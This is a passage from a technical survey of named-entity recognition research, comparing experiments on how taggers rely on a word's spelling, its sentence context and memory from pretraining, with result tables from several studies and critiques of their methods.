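Replacing every occurrence of a name with the same string leaves the rest of each sentence and the repetition of names unchanged. Precision on seen mentions hardly changes, so the tagger can learn that *the united* is a person about as reliably as it learned that *Putin* is. Recall drops by 32 points on unseen mentions and 13 on seen ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that name regularity, the recognisable form that names of one type share, is critical for labelling unseen names.

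The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Replacing *Putin* with a random string removes both its form and everything BERT learned about Putin in pretraining, so the 32 points reflect the combined effect of form and memory. The strings are not neutral either. *Analysts* looks like an ordinary plural noun, and the tagger has to label it as a name despite its form.

The rise in unseen recall from 46.7% to 54.0% is harder to interpret because the two figures describe different mentions. The 46.7% covers only the mentions whose strings were missing from training, which may well be harder to tag. The 54.0% covers almost every test mention, since nearly all are unseen when each has its own string. The precision and recall in the last column accordingly combine to an F1 of 51.6, the same as the tagger's score on the whole test set. Lin and colleagues take the rise as evidence that repeated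 names harm learning, because a tagger that can succeed by memorising names learns less from sentences. This may be true, but a fair comparison would score both taggers on the mentions that were unseen in the original text.

The last column is a better measure of context alone, since neither form nor memory can help there. The tagger reached an F1 of 61.8 on people, 39.4 on organisations and 33.3 on countries and other political places. People are also the most common type and so easier to learn, but this order is plausible because many verbs take only people as subjects.

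Models may also need less labelled text to learn context than to learn names. Lin and colleagues kept only a fraction of the training sentences but filled them with all the original names. For people, organisations and geopolitical entities, scores stopped improving noticeably once about 30% of the sentences were kept. When they instead kept all the sentences and varied the number of different names, scores continued to improve as names were added.

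To check the result on real text, Lin and colleagues built a dataset of Wikipedia sentences that mention films, television series, songs and books, whose titles follow few patterns. The tagger found 86.3% of seen titles and 71.1% of unseen ones. This 15-point gap lies between the 10-point gap on the original ACE2005 text and the 30-point gap with random strings. They attribute the gap's moderate size to capital letters and stock phrases such as *in the film*. Memory is another possible reason, because BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, possibly including the same sentences.

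### Words without sentences, sentences without words

Agarwal and colleagues removed the sentence around the word in one test and the word itself in the other. They fine-tuned BERT on CoNLL 2003, a collection of Reuters news with labelled names of people, organisations, locations and other things, and tested it on more Reuters news and on Wikipedia text. They repeated the experiment with separate training and test portions of MUC-6, an older news collection.

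The word-only version of BERT learned from single words without sentences. The context-only version needed no training of its own. It was the ordinary fine-tuned tagger, tested with one word at a time replaced by a spare vocabulary entry that has no meaning. A simple look-up table served as a baseline. It gives each word its most frequent label in training and treats every unknown word as not a name. F1 scores were:

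| Tagger | Reuters | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |

On Reuters news, the word-only tagger scores 29 points higher than the context-only tagger. On Wikipedia, the gap shrinks to six points because the word-only score falls by 22 points while the context-only score stays about the same. Much of that fall is due to fewer names in the test also appearing in the training text. About 65% of the name tokens in the Reuters test do, compared with 42% in the Wikipedia test.

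The look-up table shows what the labels alone provide, and word-only BERT scores 13 points higher on Reuters and 18 points higher on Wikipedia. This gain comes from spelling and from what BERT learned about particular names in pretraining, but the experiment does not separate the two.

The context-only score probably understates how much the sentence reveals. On Reuters, the tagger's recall was 64.1% but its precision only 43.1%, so it marked far too many words as names when the word was hidden. The spare vocabulary entry never occurred in fine-tuning, which may have contributed. An LSTM, an older kind of network, did better on Reuters, at 59.8, when trained from the start to use only the surrounding words. It reached just 30.2 on Wikipedia because some of the context it had learned was specific to Reuters. About 32% of the organisation names in the Reuters test occur in sports results such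 as *France 0 Italy 1*, and none in the Wikipedia text do. A tagger can thus rely on shortcuts in the context as well as in the spelling.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal combination would do, by counting a word as correct if either the word-only or the context-only version got it right. This gave 92.5 on Reuters, the same as the full tagger, and 86.8 on Wikipedia, nearly 12 points more than the full tagger. So for many Wikipedia names, the full tagger chose the wrong label even though the word or the context alone was enough to get the right one. The ideal score is somewhat inflated, since two guesses are more likely than one to include the right label by luck. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that attention to the word itself overwhelms information from the rest of the sentence.

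### How often context settles the type

Agarwal and colleagues gave people the same task to find out how much of the context-only tagger's failure was avoidable. Three annotators saw each sentence with one word removed and chose that word's type, or "not a name", and the researchers used the majority answer.

When people labelled a missing word from its context, the majority was right on 17 of 20 words that the context-only LSTM had labelled correctly. On 200 words that the LSTM had labelled wrongly, the majority was right on 47 and wrong on 111, and there was no majority on the other 42. People could tell that the missing word in *Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, the ___, Singapore* was a location. But they expected a person in a sentence that called Alessandra Mussolini *the granddaughter of ___'s Fascist dictator*, where the missing word was *Italy*.

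People labelled 132 of the same 200 words correctly (66%) when they saw them without their sentences. Some of the errors came from the conventions of the data. For example, Reuters sports reports use *Philadelphia* for a team, so the correct label there is organisation, but people chose location.

The 200 words are all cases where one tagger had already failed using context, so 23.5% is not how often context determines the type in ordinary text. It means that when a context-only tagger fails, reading the sentence better would usually not have helped. People are not a strict upper limit, however, since BERT, with the word hidden, was right on 53% of the 200, including about half of those that people got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues think BERT had seen similar contexts in training, which would make some of its successes specific to Reuters.

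Hiding one word of a longer name also leaves the rest visible. In *A. ___ Cooke will retire as president*, the initial and surname make it obvious that the missing word is part of a person's name. The context-only scores therefore include some evidence from the form of neighbouring words and the model's memory of them.

### Masking a word whose grammar shows elsewhere

In some tasks, the sentence nearly determines the label. Chatterjee, Schöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, studied nouns in medieval Occitan, a language of southern France. Latin had three genders, but Occitan kept only masculine and feminine, and the task is to predict which one a noun took. Occitan articles and adjectives agree with their noun in gender, so although *torista* (visitor) is ambiguous alone, *la torista* is feminine.

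Chatterjee and colleagues trained three models based on multilingual BERT and tested them on nouns missing from their training data. One received the noun without its sentence, one the sentence with the noun masked, and one the complete sentence. All three also received the noun's Latin ancestor and its Latin gender. The table gives macro F1 and accuracy:

| Input | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
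| Noun alone | 0.665 | 0.808 |
| Sentence with the noun masked | 0.902 | 0.977 |
| Complete sentence | 0.929 | 0.979 |

Masking the noun lowers the score by less than three points, while removing the sentence around it lowers it by 26. For instance, the noun-only model classified *ome* (man) as feminine, but the model with the full sentence classified it correctly, partly because of the agreeing word *aquill* (that).

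The comparison favours context more than it should, because the noun-only model's network was frozen while the other two models could adjust theirs. In a separate experiment, a more elaborate model that also received the nouns' endings and syllable patterns reached 0.822 without any sentence as input. The test set-up was different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the result suggests that 0.665 is well below what the noun itself can provide.

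The masked model's input was not limited to context, because it still included the Latin ancestor, which often resembles the hidden noun, as *festum* resembles *festa*. When Chatterjee and colleagues removed the Latin information from the complete-sentence model, its score fell from 0.929 to 0.879. They did not publish the same test for the masked model, so how well it predicts from the sentence alone is unknown. The masked model's scores also varied by about 0.1 between the three rounds of testing, more than the gap between its score and the full model's.

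Masking can even leave performance on unseen words unchanged. Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026), in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to decide whether a verb is metaphorical, as in *The committee absorbed the cost*. They removed every example of 30 verbs from the training data and compared these with 30 verbs that stayed in. The F1 scores were:

| Input | Verbs in the training data | Held-out verbs |
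|---|---|---|
| Verb and sentence | 0.817 | 0.672 |
| Sentence with the verb masked | 0.746 | 0.681 |
| Verb alone | 0.689 | 0.551 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5. For the held-out verbs, the model scores as well on the sentence without the verb as with it, and the verb alone is nearly useless. This makes sense for metaphor, which depends on how a verb fits its sentence. But masking the held-out verbs did change the predictions. Precision fell from 0.811 to 0.714 and recall rose from 0.573 to 0.650, so the model labelled more verbs metaphorical when they were masked. A masking test meant to show that a word makes no difference should also count how many labels change.

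### Adding one source at a time

Another approach is to build taggers that differ only in the information their word vectors contain. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, trained such taggers on Reuters news and tested them on Reuters, OntoNotes (a more varied English collection) and WNUT (tweets and online comments). In the simplest design, the tagger chooses each label using the word's own vector and learned scores for which labels follow which. It can use information from the rest of the sentence only if the vector already contains it.

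Taillé and colleagues compared several kinds of vector. GloVe has one fixed vector per word, learned from web text, so it provides memory without spelling or context. A second version adds a small network that reads the word's letters and learns only from the labelled text. A third uses the bottom layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. This layer also reads letters, but learned to do so in pretraining, and it ignores the sentence. The last version uses all of ELMo, whose upper layers take in the sentence. These are F1 scores on new names, those that share no content word with any training name of the same type:

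| Word vector | Reuters | OntoNotes | WNUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 61.7 | 38.5 | 3.2 |
| GloVe and letters | 69.8 | 55.6 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, bottom layer | 68.6 | 56.8 | 32.4 |
| ELMo, all layers | 80.1 | 69.5 | 37.5 |

Adding character information to GloVe raised the score on new names by 8 points on Reuters and by 17 on both OntoNotes and WNUT. Spelling therefore helps more under domain shift, at least for a tagger with little other information. Adding ELMo's upper layers raised the score by another 12 or 13 points on Reuters and OntoNotes, but by only 5 on WNUT, whose sentences are least like news text. On Reuters, all four versions scored between 92 and 94 on names that appear in the same form in the training text, so the extra information made little difference for those names.

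Learning spelling during pretraining, rather than from labelled text, helped only on WNUT. About 20% of the words in WNUT's names have no GloVe vector, compared with 5% on Reuters and 3% on OntoNotes, so the tagger depends far more on spelling there.

The separation is not perfect. A network that takes letters as input can also memorise whole common words, so ELMo's bottom layer probably encodes some memorised words as well as form. The pretrained models were frozen, and fine-tuning could change the balance.

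### Estimating pretraining exposure

Memory is the hardest source to remove because a researcher cannot easily make a model forget a name. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) tested for reliance on memory in eight large language models by replacing the labels *PER* and *LOC* with arbitrary letters such as *B* and *C* and fine-tuning the models on the relabelled data. F1 changed by less than 0.2 points on average, and they concluded that the models do not rely on memorised links between names and labels.

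This rules out only memory of a name paired with its label word. The names themselves did not change, so a model that learned about Václav Havel in pretraining can still learn from the training examples that people get the letter *B*, and label *Havel* from memory. Zhan and colleagues' error analysis points to such knowledge. Llama 3.1 found the name in *Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta*, which a BERT-based tagger missed, and they attribute this to its wider world knowledge. Llama 3.1 also labelled *Permian* in *Permian cash prices* as a location, although the annotation rules put such uses in the miscellaneous class, and they attribute this error to associations from pretraining.

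A more direct method is to estimate how often each name appeared in the pretraining data and compare the model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar names. Epure and Hennequin (2023) did this in *A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition*, using requests for music recommendations from Reddit. The task was to find artists and titles in requests such as *looking for music similar to yamashita*. The requests are in lower case, so capitalization doesn't help identify names. New artists and songs appear constantly, and many titles consist of ordinary words.

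Epure and Hennequin fine-tuned BERT on part of the queries. Because BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, they used a name's popularity there to estimate exposure. For an entity $e$,

$$\mathrm{expo}(e) = \begin{cases} \log |S| - \log \mathrm{rank}(e) & \text{if } e \text{ is in Wikipedia,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the set of all entities in Wikipedia and $\mathrm{rank}(e)$ is the position of $e$ when they are sorted from most to least popular. Suppose there are five million entities and the logarithm is natural. The entity at rank 50 scores 11.5, and the one at rank two million scores 0.9. The Beatles, Elvis and Pink Floyd were among the highest scorers.

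By this estimate, between 43% and 51% of the distinct names in each test set appeared in BERT's pretraining data, but only 11% to 15% appeared in the labelled training queries. An ordinary split into seen and unseen words would therefore count most of the names that appeared in pretraining as unseen.

Epure and Hennequin defined the groups differently. A name counted as seen if it occurred in the training queries or had an exposure score above 1. With a natural logarithm, this second condition admits the most popular 37% of Wikipedia's entities. A name counted as unseen if its score was 0 and none of the human annotators knew it. They dropped the names in between. Recall was:

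| | Artists, seen | Artists, unseen | Titles, seen | Titles, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| People | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

BERT's recall is 12 points lower on unseen names, for both artists and titles, which fits the idea that memory helps. Recall on these names is still about 0.7, so the tagger also gets a good deal from the query. The 12 points do not measure memory alone, because the annotators also did worse on unseen names. They probably knew many of the famous names. Famous names may also occur in clearer queries, which would help people and BERT equally.

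The exposure scores also contain errors. Epure and Hennequin checked 300 names by hand and found that their program had handled 82% correctly, including names that really were missing from Wikipedia. It had matched another 14% to the wrong musical entity. More fundamentally, the score measures how famous an artist is rather than how often the string appeared in the model's training data. One query mentions bands called *sales* and *porches*. Both words surely appeared thousands of times in BERT's training data, almost always as ordinary nouns, which may make the names harder to detect than an unknown word would be.

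When a model's pretraining text is public, researchers can count how often a word or name occurs in it instead of estimating. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often each country was mentioned in the training text of OLMo-2, an open language model, up to each saved checkpoint. The count combines variants such as *U.S.A.* and *United States*. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) counts exact matches of each name in the Pile, a large public text collection.

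Counting all variants of a country's name together measures the tagger's exposure to the country, but it can hide that one spelling was rare in the training data. Counting only the exact wording captures the spelling but mixes different uses of a word, such as the band *sales* and the ordinary noun. Checking a sample of occurrences by hand to see how many are names would reduce this confusion.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) offers a partial solution for models whose pretraining text is not public. It trained a statistical model to predict how often terms occurred in OLMo-7B's pretraining text from OLMo-7B's internal representations. It then applied this predictor to another language model without using counts from that model's training text.

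A word's frequency in general English is a substitute that is easier to obtain, and Kurtyigit and colleagues used it for their verbs. Among verbs in the training data, more frequent ones had higher F1 scores (a rank correlation of 0.42). Among held-out verbs there was no reliable relation (−0.13). They infer that pretraining frequency does not drive performance on new verbs. But the held-out verbs include *make*, *go*, *find* and *keep*, and even the rarer ones, such as *collect*, are common words. All of them appear often in RoBERTa's pretraining data, so the test doesn't cover words that are rare there.

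For some words, researchers do not need to estimate whether a model saw them during pretraining. A model pretrained before 2020 cannot have seen *COVID-19*, and Mo and colleagues create unfamiliar drug names by swapping the stems and affixes of real ones.

### What each test isolates

The tests differ in which evidence they leave the tagger, and each changes something else along the way:

| Test | Evidence it leaves or isolates | What else it changes |
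|---|---|---|
| One random string per name (Lin and colleagues) | Context, and names memorised from the labelled text | Removes pretraining memory along with form; some strings suggest a wrong label |
| New random string per mention (Lin and colleagues) | Context | Makes nearly every mention unseen, so the unseen group is no longer the same |
| Word without its sentence (Agarwal and colleagues) | Form and memory together | Leaves ambiguous names such as *Philadelphia* with no evidence to settle them |
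| Word hidden only in testing (Agarwal and colleagues) | Context | Gives the tagger an unfamiliar input; other words of a long name stay visible |
| Word masked in training and testing (Chatterjee and colleagues) | Context | Lets the model adapt to the gap; here the Latin ancestor still hints at the noun |
| Letters added to fixed word vectors (Taillé and colleagues) | Form | Adds a network that has only the labelled text to learn from |
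| Upper layers added to a pretrained model (Taillé and colleagues) | Context learned in pretraining | Enlarges the model, which may also store more about particular names |
| Label names replaced by letters (Zhan and colleagues) | Memory of label words | Leaves the names intact, so knowledge about them can still help |
| Scores split by estimated exposure (Epure and Hennequin) | Memory | Compares different names, and famous ones may be easier for other reasons |

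## Where the form of a word misleads the tagger

A tagger that relies on what it has learned about words and their spelling makes several kinds of error. They differ in cause, and also in whether separate scores for seen and unseen words will reveal them:

| Kind of failure | Example | Cause | Where the error appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new name has an unfamiliar pattern | *COVID-19*, a disease | Few or no labelled diseases have this shape | Unseen words |
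| A pattern has another meaning in the target domain | *wingless*, a fly gene | Outside fly research, *-less* usually marks an adjective | Mostly unseen words, though a change in capitals affects both groups |
| A name resembles names of another kind | *Adomite*, a surname | Many minerals end in *-ite* | Unseen words |
| A familiar word has a new label | *Obama*, a Japanese town | The tagger has learned the usual label | Seen words, if the usual label comes from the labelled text |

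### New names with unfamiliar patterns

Names in the news change over the years, so a text from the 1990s mentions Yeltsin where a later one mentions Putin. In *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017) call this entity drift. They tested taggers from before BERT and found that the leading ones relied heavily on the name forms in their training data.

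Medicine has the same problem in a sharper form, because new diseases keep appearing and one drug can have several names. Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, therefore sorted test mentions into three groups instead of two. Each mention in their data has a written form $e$ and an identifier $c$ for the disease or chemical it names. If $E$ and $C$ are the forms and identifiers in the training text, the groups are

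$$\text{memorised: } e \in E,\ c \in C; \qquad \text{synonym: } e \notin E,\ c \in C; \qquad \text{new concept: } e \notin E,\ c \notin C.$$

*Motrin* is a brand name for ibuprofen, so it counts as a synonym if the training text contains only *ibuprofen*. The main model was BioBERT, a version of BERT with further pretraining on biomedical papers from the PubMed database. Kim and Kang fine-tuned it on two collections of labelled abstracts, NCBI-disease and BC5CDR. They measured only recall for the three groups, since a false alarm matches no real mention and so belongs to no group. Recall, in per cent, was:

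| Labelled text | Model | Memorised | Synonym | New concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR diseases | BioBERT | 93.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| BC5CDR diseases | BERT | 91.5 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
| BC5CDR diseases | List of training names | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BC5CDR chemicals | BioBERT | 97.8 | 82.1 | 87.0 |
| NCBI diseases | BioBERT | 95.5 | 80.9 | 84.1 |

BioBERT's overall recall on the BC5CDR diseases was 86.3%, which looks good because 62% of the test mentions are memorised. A plain list of the training names finds more of the memorised mentions than BioBERT does.

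BioBERT found more of the new concepts than of the synonyms on two of the three datasets, so whether a name follows a familiar pattern seems to matter more than whether the concept is new. A newly described condition called "something syndrome" is easy to recognise, but an old drug with a fanciful brand name may not be.

BioBERT's advantage over BERT is about two points on memorised disease names in BC5CDR and more than ten on the others. BioBERT had presumably seen some of these other names in PubMed. Kim and Kang therefore tested it on *COVID-19*, a name it could not have seen because its pretraining predates the pandemic. They collected 5,000 sentences containing the name from PubMed abstracts published up to March 2021. BioBERT found 45.7% of the mentions after fine-tuning on NCBI-disease and 3.4% after fine-tuning on BC5CDR.

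They then replaced *COVID-19* with *COVID* throughout and left the sentences otherwise unchanged. Recall rose to 85.8% and 55.1%. The gain came from removing *-19* rather than from better context or memory, since the context was the same and BioBERT had almost certainly seen neither spelling. Many of the sentences contained enough evidence for a disease, as in *treatment of COVID-19 patients with hypoxia*, but the tagger did not use it until the spelling changed.

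The test has two limits. A mention counted as found only if the tagger marked all of *COVID-19*, so part of the gain may come from cases where the tagger had stopped at *COVID*. The form of *COVID* also isn't neutral, since many diseases have abbreviations in capitals. The test therefore compares a form that fits a disease with one that doesn't, and some of the 85.8% still comes from form.

Changing the training text instead of the test text gave similar evidence. Kim and Kang replaced a few disease abbreviations in the training text with invented names such as *IST-5* and *CHF-113*. One replacement raised recall on *COVID-19* from 45.7% to 51.0% for NCBI-disease and from 3.4% to 14.8% for BC5CDR. Ten replacements raised it to 56.6% and 27.6%. More data without names of this form did not have this effect. After training on MedMentions, which has several times as many disease mentions as either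 collection, BioBERT found only 12.7% of the *COVID-19* mentions.

Other disease names are odd in other ways. Kim and Kang took names from a database of rare disorders and kept those that BioBERT could not find even in the database's description of the disease. In PubMed abstracts, BioBERT then found 1.0% of the mentions of *47, XXY*, 31.0% of *VACTERL association*, 50.6% of *pinta* and 66.8% of *geographic tongue*. Because Kim and Kang selected names that BioBERT had already missed, these examples show what difficult names look like but not how common they are.

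### Patterns that change meaning between domains

Taggers trained on BC5CDR found *COVID-19* much less often than those trained on NCBI-disease, and the names in the two corpora help explain why. BC5CDR contains many chemicals with names such as *MK-486* and *FLA-63*. In the disease version of the corpus only diseases have labels, so a tagger can learn from these chemicals that letters followed by a hyphen and a number are not a disease. NCBI-disease contains the disease name *EA-2*. When Kim and Kang changed it to *EA* in the training text, recall on *COVID-19* fell from 45.7% to 11.2%. NCBI-disease also has several times more abbreviations, which probably helped too.

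Capital letters can change meaning for a whole text at once. In edited English, a word without a capital is rarely a name, but many tweets and most speech transcripts don't follow the convention. Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, trained taggers on ordinary news text and tested them on the same kind of text with and without its capitals. They also trained taggers on text in lower case. The scores are F1 for names and accuracy for parts of speech:

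| Training text | Test text | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 92.45 | 97.85 |
| Normal | Lower case | 34.46 | 88.66 |
| Lower case | Lower case | 89.32 | 97.45 |

The last row separates two effects of removing capitals. Losing the information they carry lowers scores by only 3 points for names and 0.4 for parts of speech when the tagger has learned to do without them. The other 55 and 9 points are lost because a tagger that hasn't learned this still treats a small initial letter as evidence against a name, although it is no evidence in text without capitals.

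Capitals provide more information in some texts than in others. The same change to training and test text lowered the Stanford tagger's score by almost five points on the fan wiki that Hansen and van der Goot used, compared with 0.4 here. The drop was larger probably in part because the Stanford tagger was not pretrained.

Unusual capitalization can also cause tagging errors. *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition* (2019) reports that taggers are surprisingly brittle on all-caps text, which people read only slightly more slowly than normal text. Twitter users drop capitals for convenience and add them for emphasis, and *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (2014) attributes errors by both part-of-speech and name taggers to these habits.

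Endings can be just as local. Biologists who study fruit flies often give genes descriptive names such as *wingless*, while yeast genes have symbols such as *tL(CAA)G3*. In fly research, *-less* is therefore some evidence for a gene. Elsewhere it normally marks an adjective. Jiang and Zhai (2006), in *Exploiting Domain Structure for Named Entity Recognition*, trained a gene tagger on abstracts about two species and tested it on a third:

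| Training species | Test species | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, mouse | Yeast | 0.557 | 0.466 |
| Fly, yeast | Mouse | 0.571 | 0.335 |
| Mouse, yeast | Fly | 0.583 | 0.097 |

A tagger that has learned gene names from mice and yeast misses over 90% of fly genes, though its precision hardly varies. Many fly genes presumably look like ordinary English words. The tagger had no pretraining, and its labels came from noisy automatic matching against lists of gene names, both of which also lower the absolute figures. Context was more stable across species. Jiang and Zhai give *expression* and *encode* as nearby words that indicate a gene in any organism.

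### Names that resemble other kinds of name

In the sentence *I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site*, several large language models labeled *Adomite* as a substance. The name resembles that of the mineral adamite, and many mineral names end in *-ite*, but Adomite is a real surname and no substance has that name. The next sentence contains the word "culprit", which makes it more likely that Adomite is a person.

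The example comes from Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*. They collected about 12,000 real names that differ by exactly one letter from a place (*Canad*), a company (*Versache*), a syndrome, a bacterium or a mineral. They removed any name that also belonged to something other than a person, and placed the rest in short two-sentence texts that could be about either a person or a thing. The models received a prompt asking them to find personal information. As a baseline, the same texts also appeared with 200 common American first names. The table shows the share of names that each system recognised as people's names:

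| | Common names | Like places | Like companies | Like syndromes | Like bacteria | Like minerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Flair, a conventional tagger | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

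The last row comes from a survey of 204 people. It is not directly comparable with the other rows, because the survey used names that the models often got wrong.

The wide differences between columns probably have as much to do with the sentences as with the names. The texts for place-like names refer to the named thing as *she*, and survey respondents took even real places for people in 71% of cases. The texts for mineral-like names contain sentences such as *I quietly reflected on Adomite*, which fit a mineral as well as a person, and respondents took only 23% of real minerals for people. The models' scores on the two groups differ in the same direction. When the sentence suggests a person, the models mostly label the name as a person, and when the sentence is ambiguous, they rely on the spelling.

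Labelling *Adomite* a mineral in a neutral sentence is a reasonable guess, but it is harmful when the labels are used to remove personal information. GPT-4o labelled a third of the company-like names as organisations, and a removal program might still delete those. It left 84% of the mineral-like names out of its answer. The prompt had no category for minerals, so a name the model classifies as a mineral is not reported and stays in the text. People with rare names are the most exposed.

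Pham and colleagues also ran simulated conversations through Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising how people use its models without revealing who they are. Some simulated users asked the assistant to keep a name as written even if it looked like a typing error. The request raised the share of summaries containing the name from 3.9% to 18.2% for look-alike names, but the share for common names stayed at 7.6%.

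The models can treat such words as names. When the prompt included one worked example, with a woman called *Italys*, the share of look-alike names that Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised rose from 0.78 to 0.95. However, every text in the benchmark contains a person's name, so a model that responded to the example by taking every strange word for a person would score just as well. The benchmark can't show whether the model would also mislabel *adamite* as a person.

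Newer models have closed most of the gap without such help. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash recognised 92% to 93% of the look-alike names and reported no false ones.

### Familiar words with new labels

A tagger can also fail on words that appeared in its training data. Kim and Kang examined 100 of BioBERT's errors on synonyms and new concepts in BC5CDR and attributed 36 of them to the labels that single words had in training. *Encephalopathy* had always been the first word of a disease name, so the tagger began the name in the wrong place in *acute encephalopathy*. *MI*, short for myocardial infarction, had also always come first, so in *anterior infarction (ANT-MI)* the tagger found the full name but missed the abbreviation, where *MI* comes second.

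These mentions count as unseen, although the words that caused the errors are seen. Whether the errors affect a score for unseen items depends on whether the score counts words or whole names.

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, tested one-word names, which don't have this ambiguity. They searched Wikipedia for sentences where the nearby words make clear that a name has an unusual meaning, such as *Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture*, and collected control sentences with the same names in their usual meaning. BERT, fine-tuned on the Reuters news in CoNLL 2003, scored an F1 of 75.5 on the 5,275 unusual sentences and 98.7 on the control set. Taggers that used frozen vectors from pretrained models matched BERT on ordinary news but scored only 28 to 38 on the unusual sentences.

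Ghaddar and colleagues kept a sentence only if an older tagger had been confidently wrong about the name and a simple model that saw only the context had been confidently right, so the score of 75.5 does not estimate how often BERT fails on ordinary text. The comparison with the control set is still sound evidence, because the names are identical and the taggers almost always found where each name began and ended.

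*Obama* is very unlikely to have occurred in Reuters news from the 1990s. If a tagger trained on that news labels the town of Obama as a person, it must be relying on what the model learned in pretraining. A split based on the labelled text would still count *Obama* as an unseen word.

When the misleading label comes from the labelled text itself, the errors fall on words the tagger saw in training. The clearest figures come from *Padārtha* (Sarkar, Ray and colleagues, 2026), which labels 108,335 mentions of names in the *Mahābhārata*, an ancient Sanskrit epic, with 18 fine-grained types that include gods, sages, humans, animals and divine weapons. The same name can have more than one type. *Aśvatthāman*, for instance, names both a warrior and an elephant, and humans outnumber ordinary animals in the training text by about 450 to one. The 5,000 test verses were chosen to contain rare names,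 so half of their 21,499 mentions have forms absent from the training text.

Sarkar and colleagues then picked out 1,227 test mentions whose correct type differs from the usual type of the same form. The table gives recall on all seen and unseen mentions, followed by what happened to the 1,227, in per cent:

| Model | Seen | Unseen | Unusual type: correct | Unusual type: wrong label | Unusual type: not found |
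|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRF, an older tagger with spelling features | 63.7 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 25.7 | 66.0 |
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 72.5 | 18.3 | 24.2 | 32.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 75.2 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 32.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, fine-tuned | 68.4 | 18.8 | 25.3 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted with examples | 76.4 | 55.6 | 59.5 | 27.1 | 13.3 |

MuRIL, a BERT-like model for Indian languages, found and correctly labelled 72.5% of the seen mentions but only 24.2% of those with an unusual type. All three fine-tuned models gave these mentions a wrong label at least as often as the right one. Sarkar and colleagues describe this as a trap in which models default to a name's most frequent type.

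The score on unseen words excludes these errors, since a form has a usual type only if it has occurred with labels. The score on seen words includes them, but the 1,227 mentions are only about 12% of the seen ones. If MuRIL's recall on them is 24.2%, its recall on the remaining seen mentions must be about 79%, so removing every unusual case would raise the seen score by only six points. A researcher who saw 72.5% on seen words and 18.3% on unseen words would naturally conclude that the tagger's problem was unseen names.

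The middle column counts any wrong label, so the figures don't prove that every wrong label was the name's usual one. The models also missed many of these mentions entirely, which a habit of choosing the most frequent type does not obviously explain. The expert labels are open to dispute too, since a second expert agreed with the first on 79.7% of the fine-grained types in 1,000 verses.

The verses usually contain the evidence needed to choose a type. Sarkar and colleagues trained one classifier on the name alone and another on the verse with the name masked. For each mention they calculated

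$$\log_2 \frac{p_x(y)}{p_0(y)},$$

where $p_x(y)$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct type $y$ and $p_0(y)$ is that type's share of the training mentions. A positive value means that the input helped. Without the rarest types, the average was +1.19 for the verse and −0.31 for the name. So the verse more than doubled the probability of the correct type, while the name lowered it by about a fifth. Names can do worse than nothing because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes, and a name-only classifier has little but spelling to go on for the unseen half. On Reuters news, Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite order, with the word more useful than its context.

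Gemini 3 Flash did much better than the fine-tuned models on unseen names and unusual types. It may have seen the epic in pretraining, as Sarkar and colleagues point out, although not with these labels. It also saw only a few examples in its prompt, so it had less chance to learn the patterns of this corpus. It still gave 27.1% of the unusual cases a wrong label, about as many as Gemma. It did better mostly because it found names that the others missed.

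### Conditions that predict failure

A simple model of the tagger shows when form will win over a sentence that points to the right answer. Let $e$ be the word's form, $c$ its sentence, $y$ the correct label and $y'$ a wrong one. If the tagger weighs form and sentence separately, it prefers the wrong label when

$$\frac{P_S(y' \mid e)}{P_S(y \mid e)} > \frac{P(c \mid y)}{P(c \mid y')},$$

where $P_S$ is a proportion in the source text. The left side is the odds that the source text gives for the wrong label, judging by form alone. The right side is how strongly the sentence favours the correct one.

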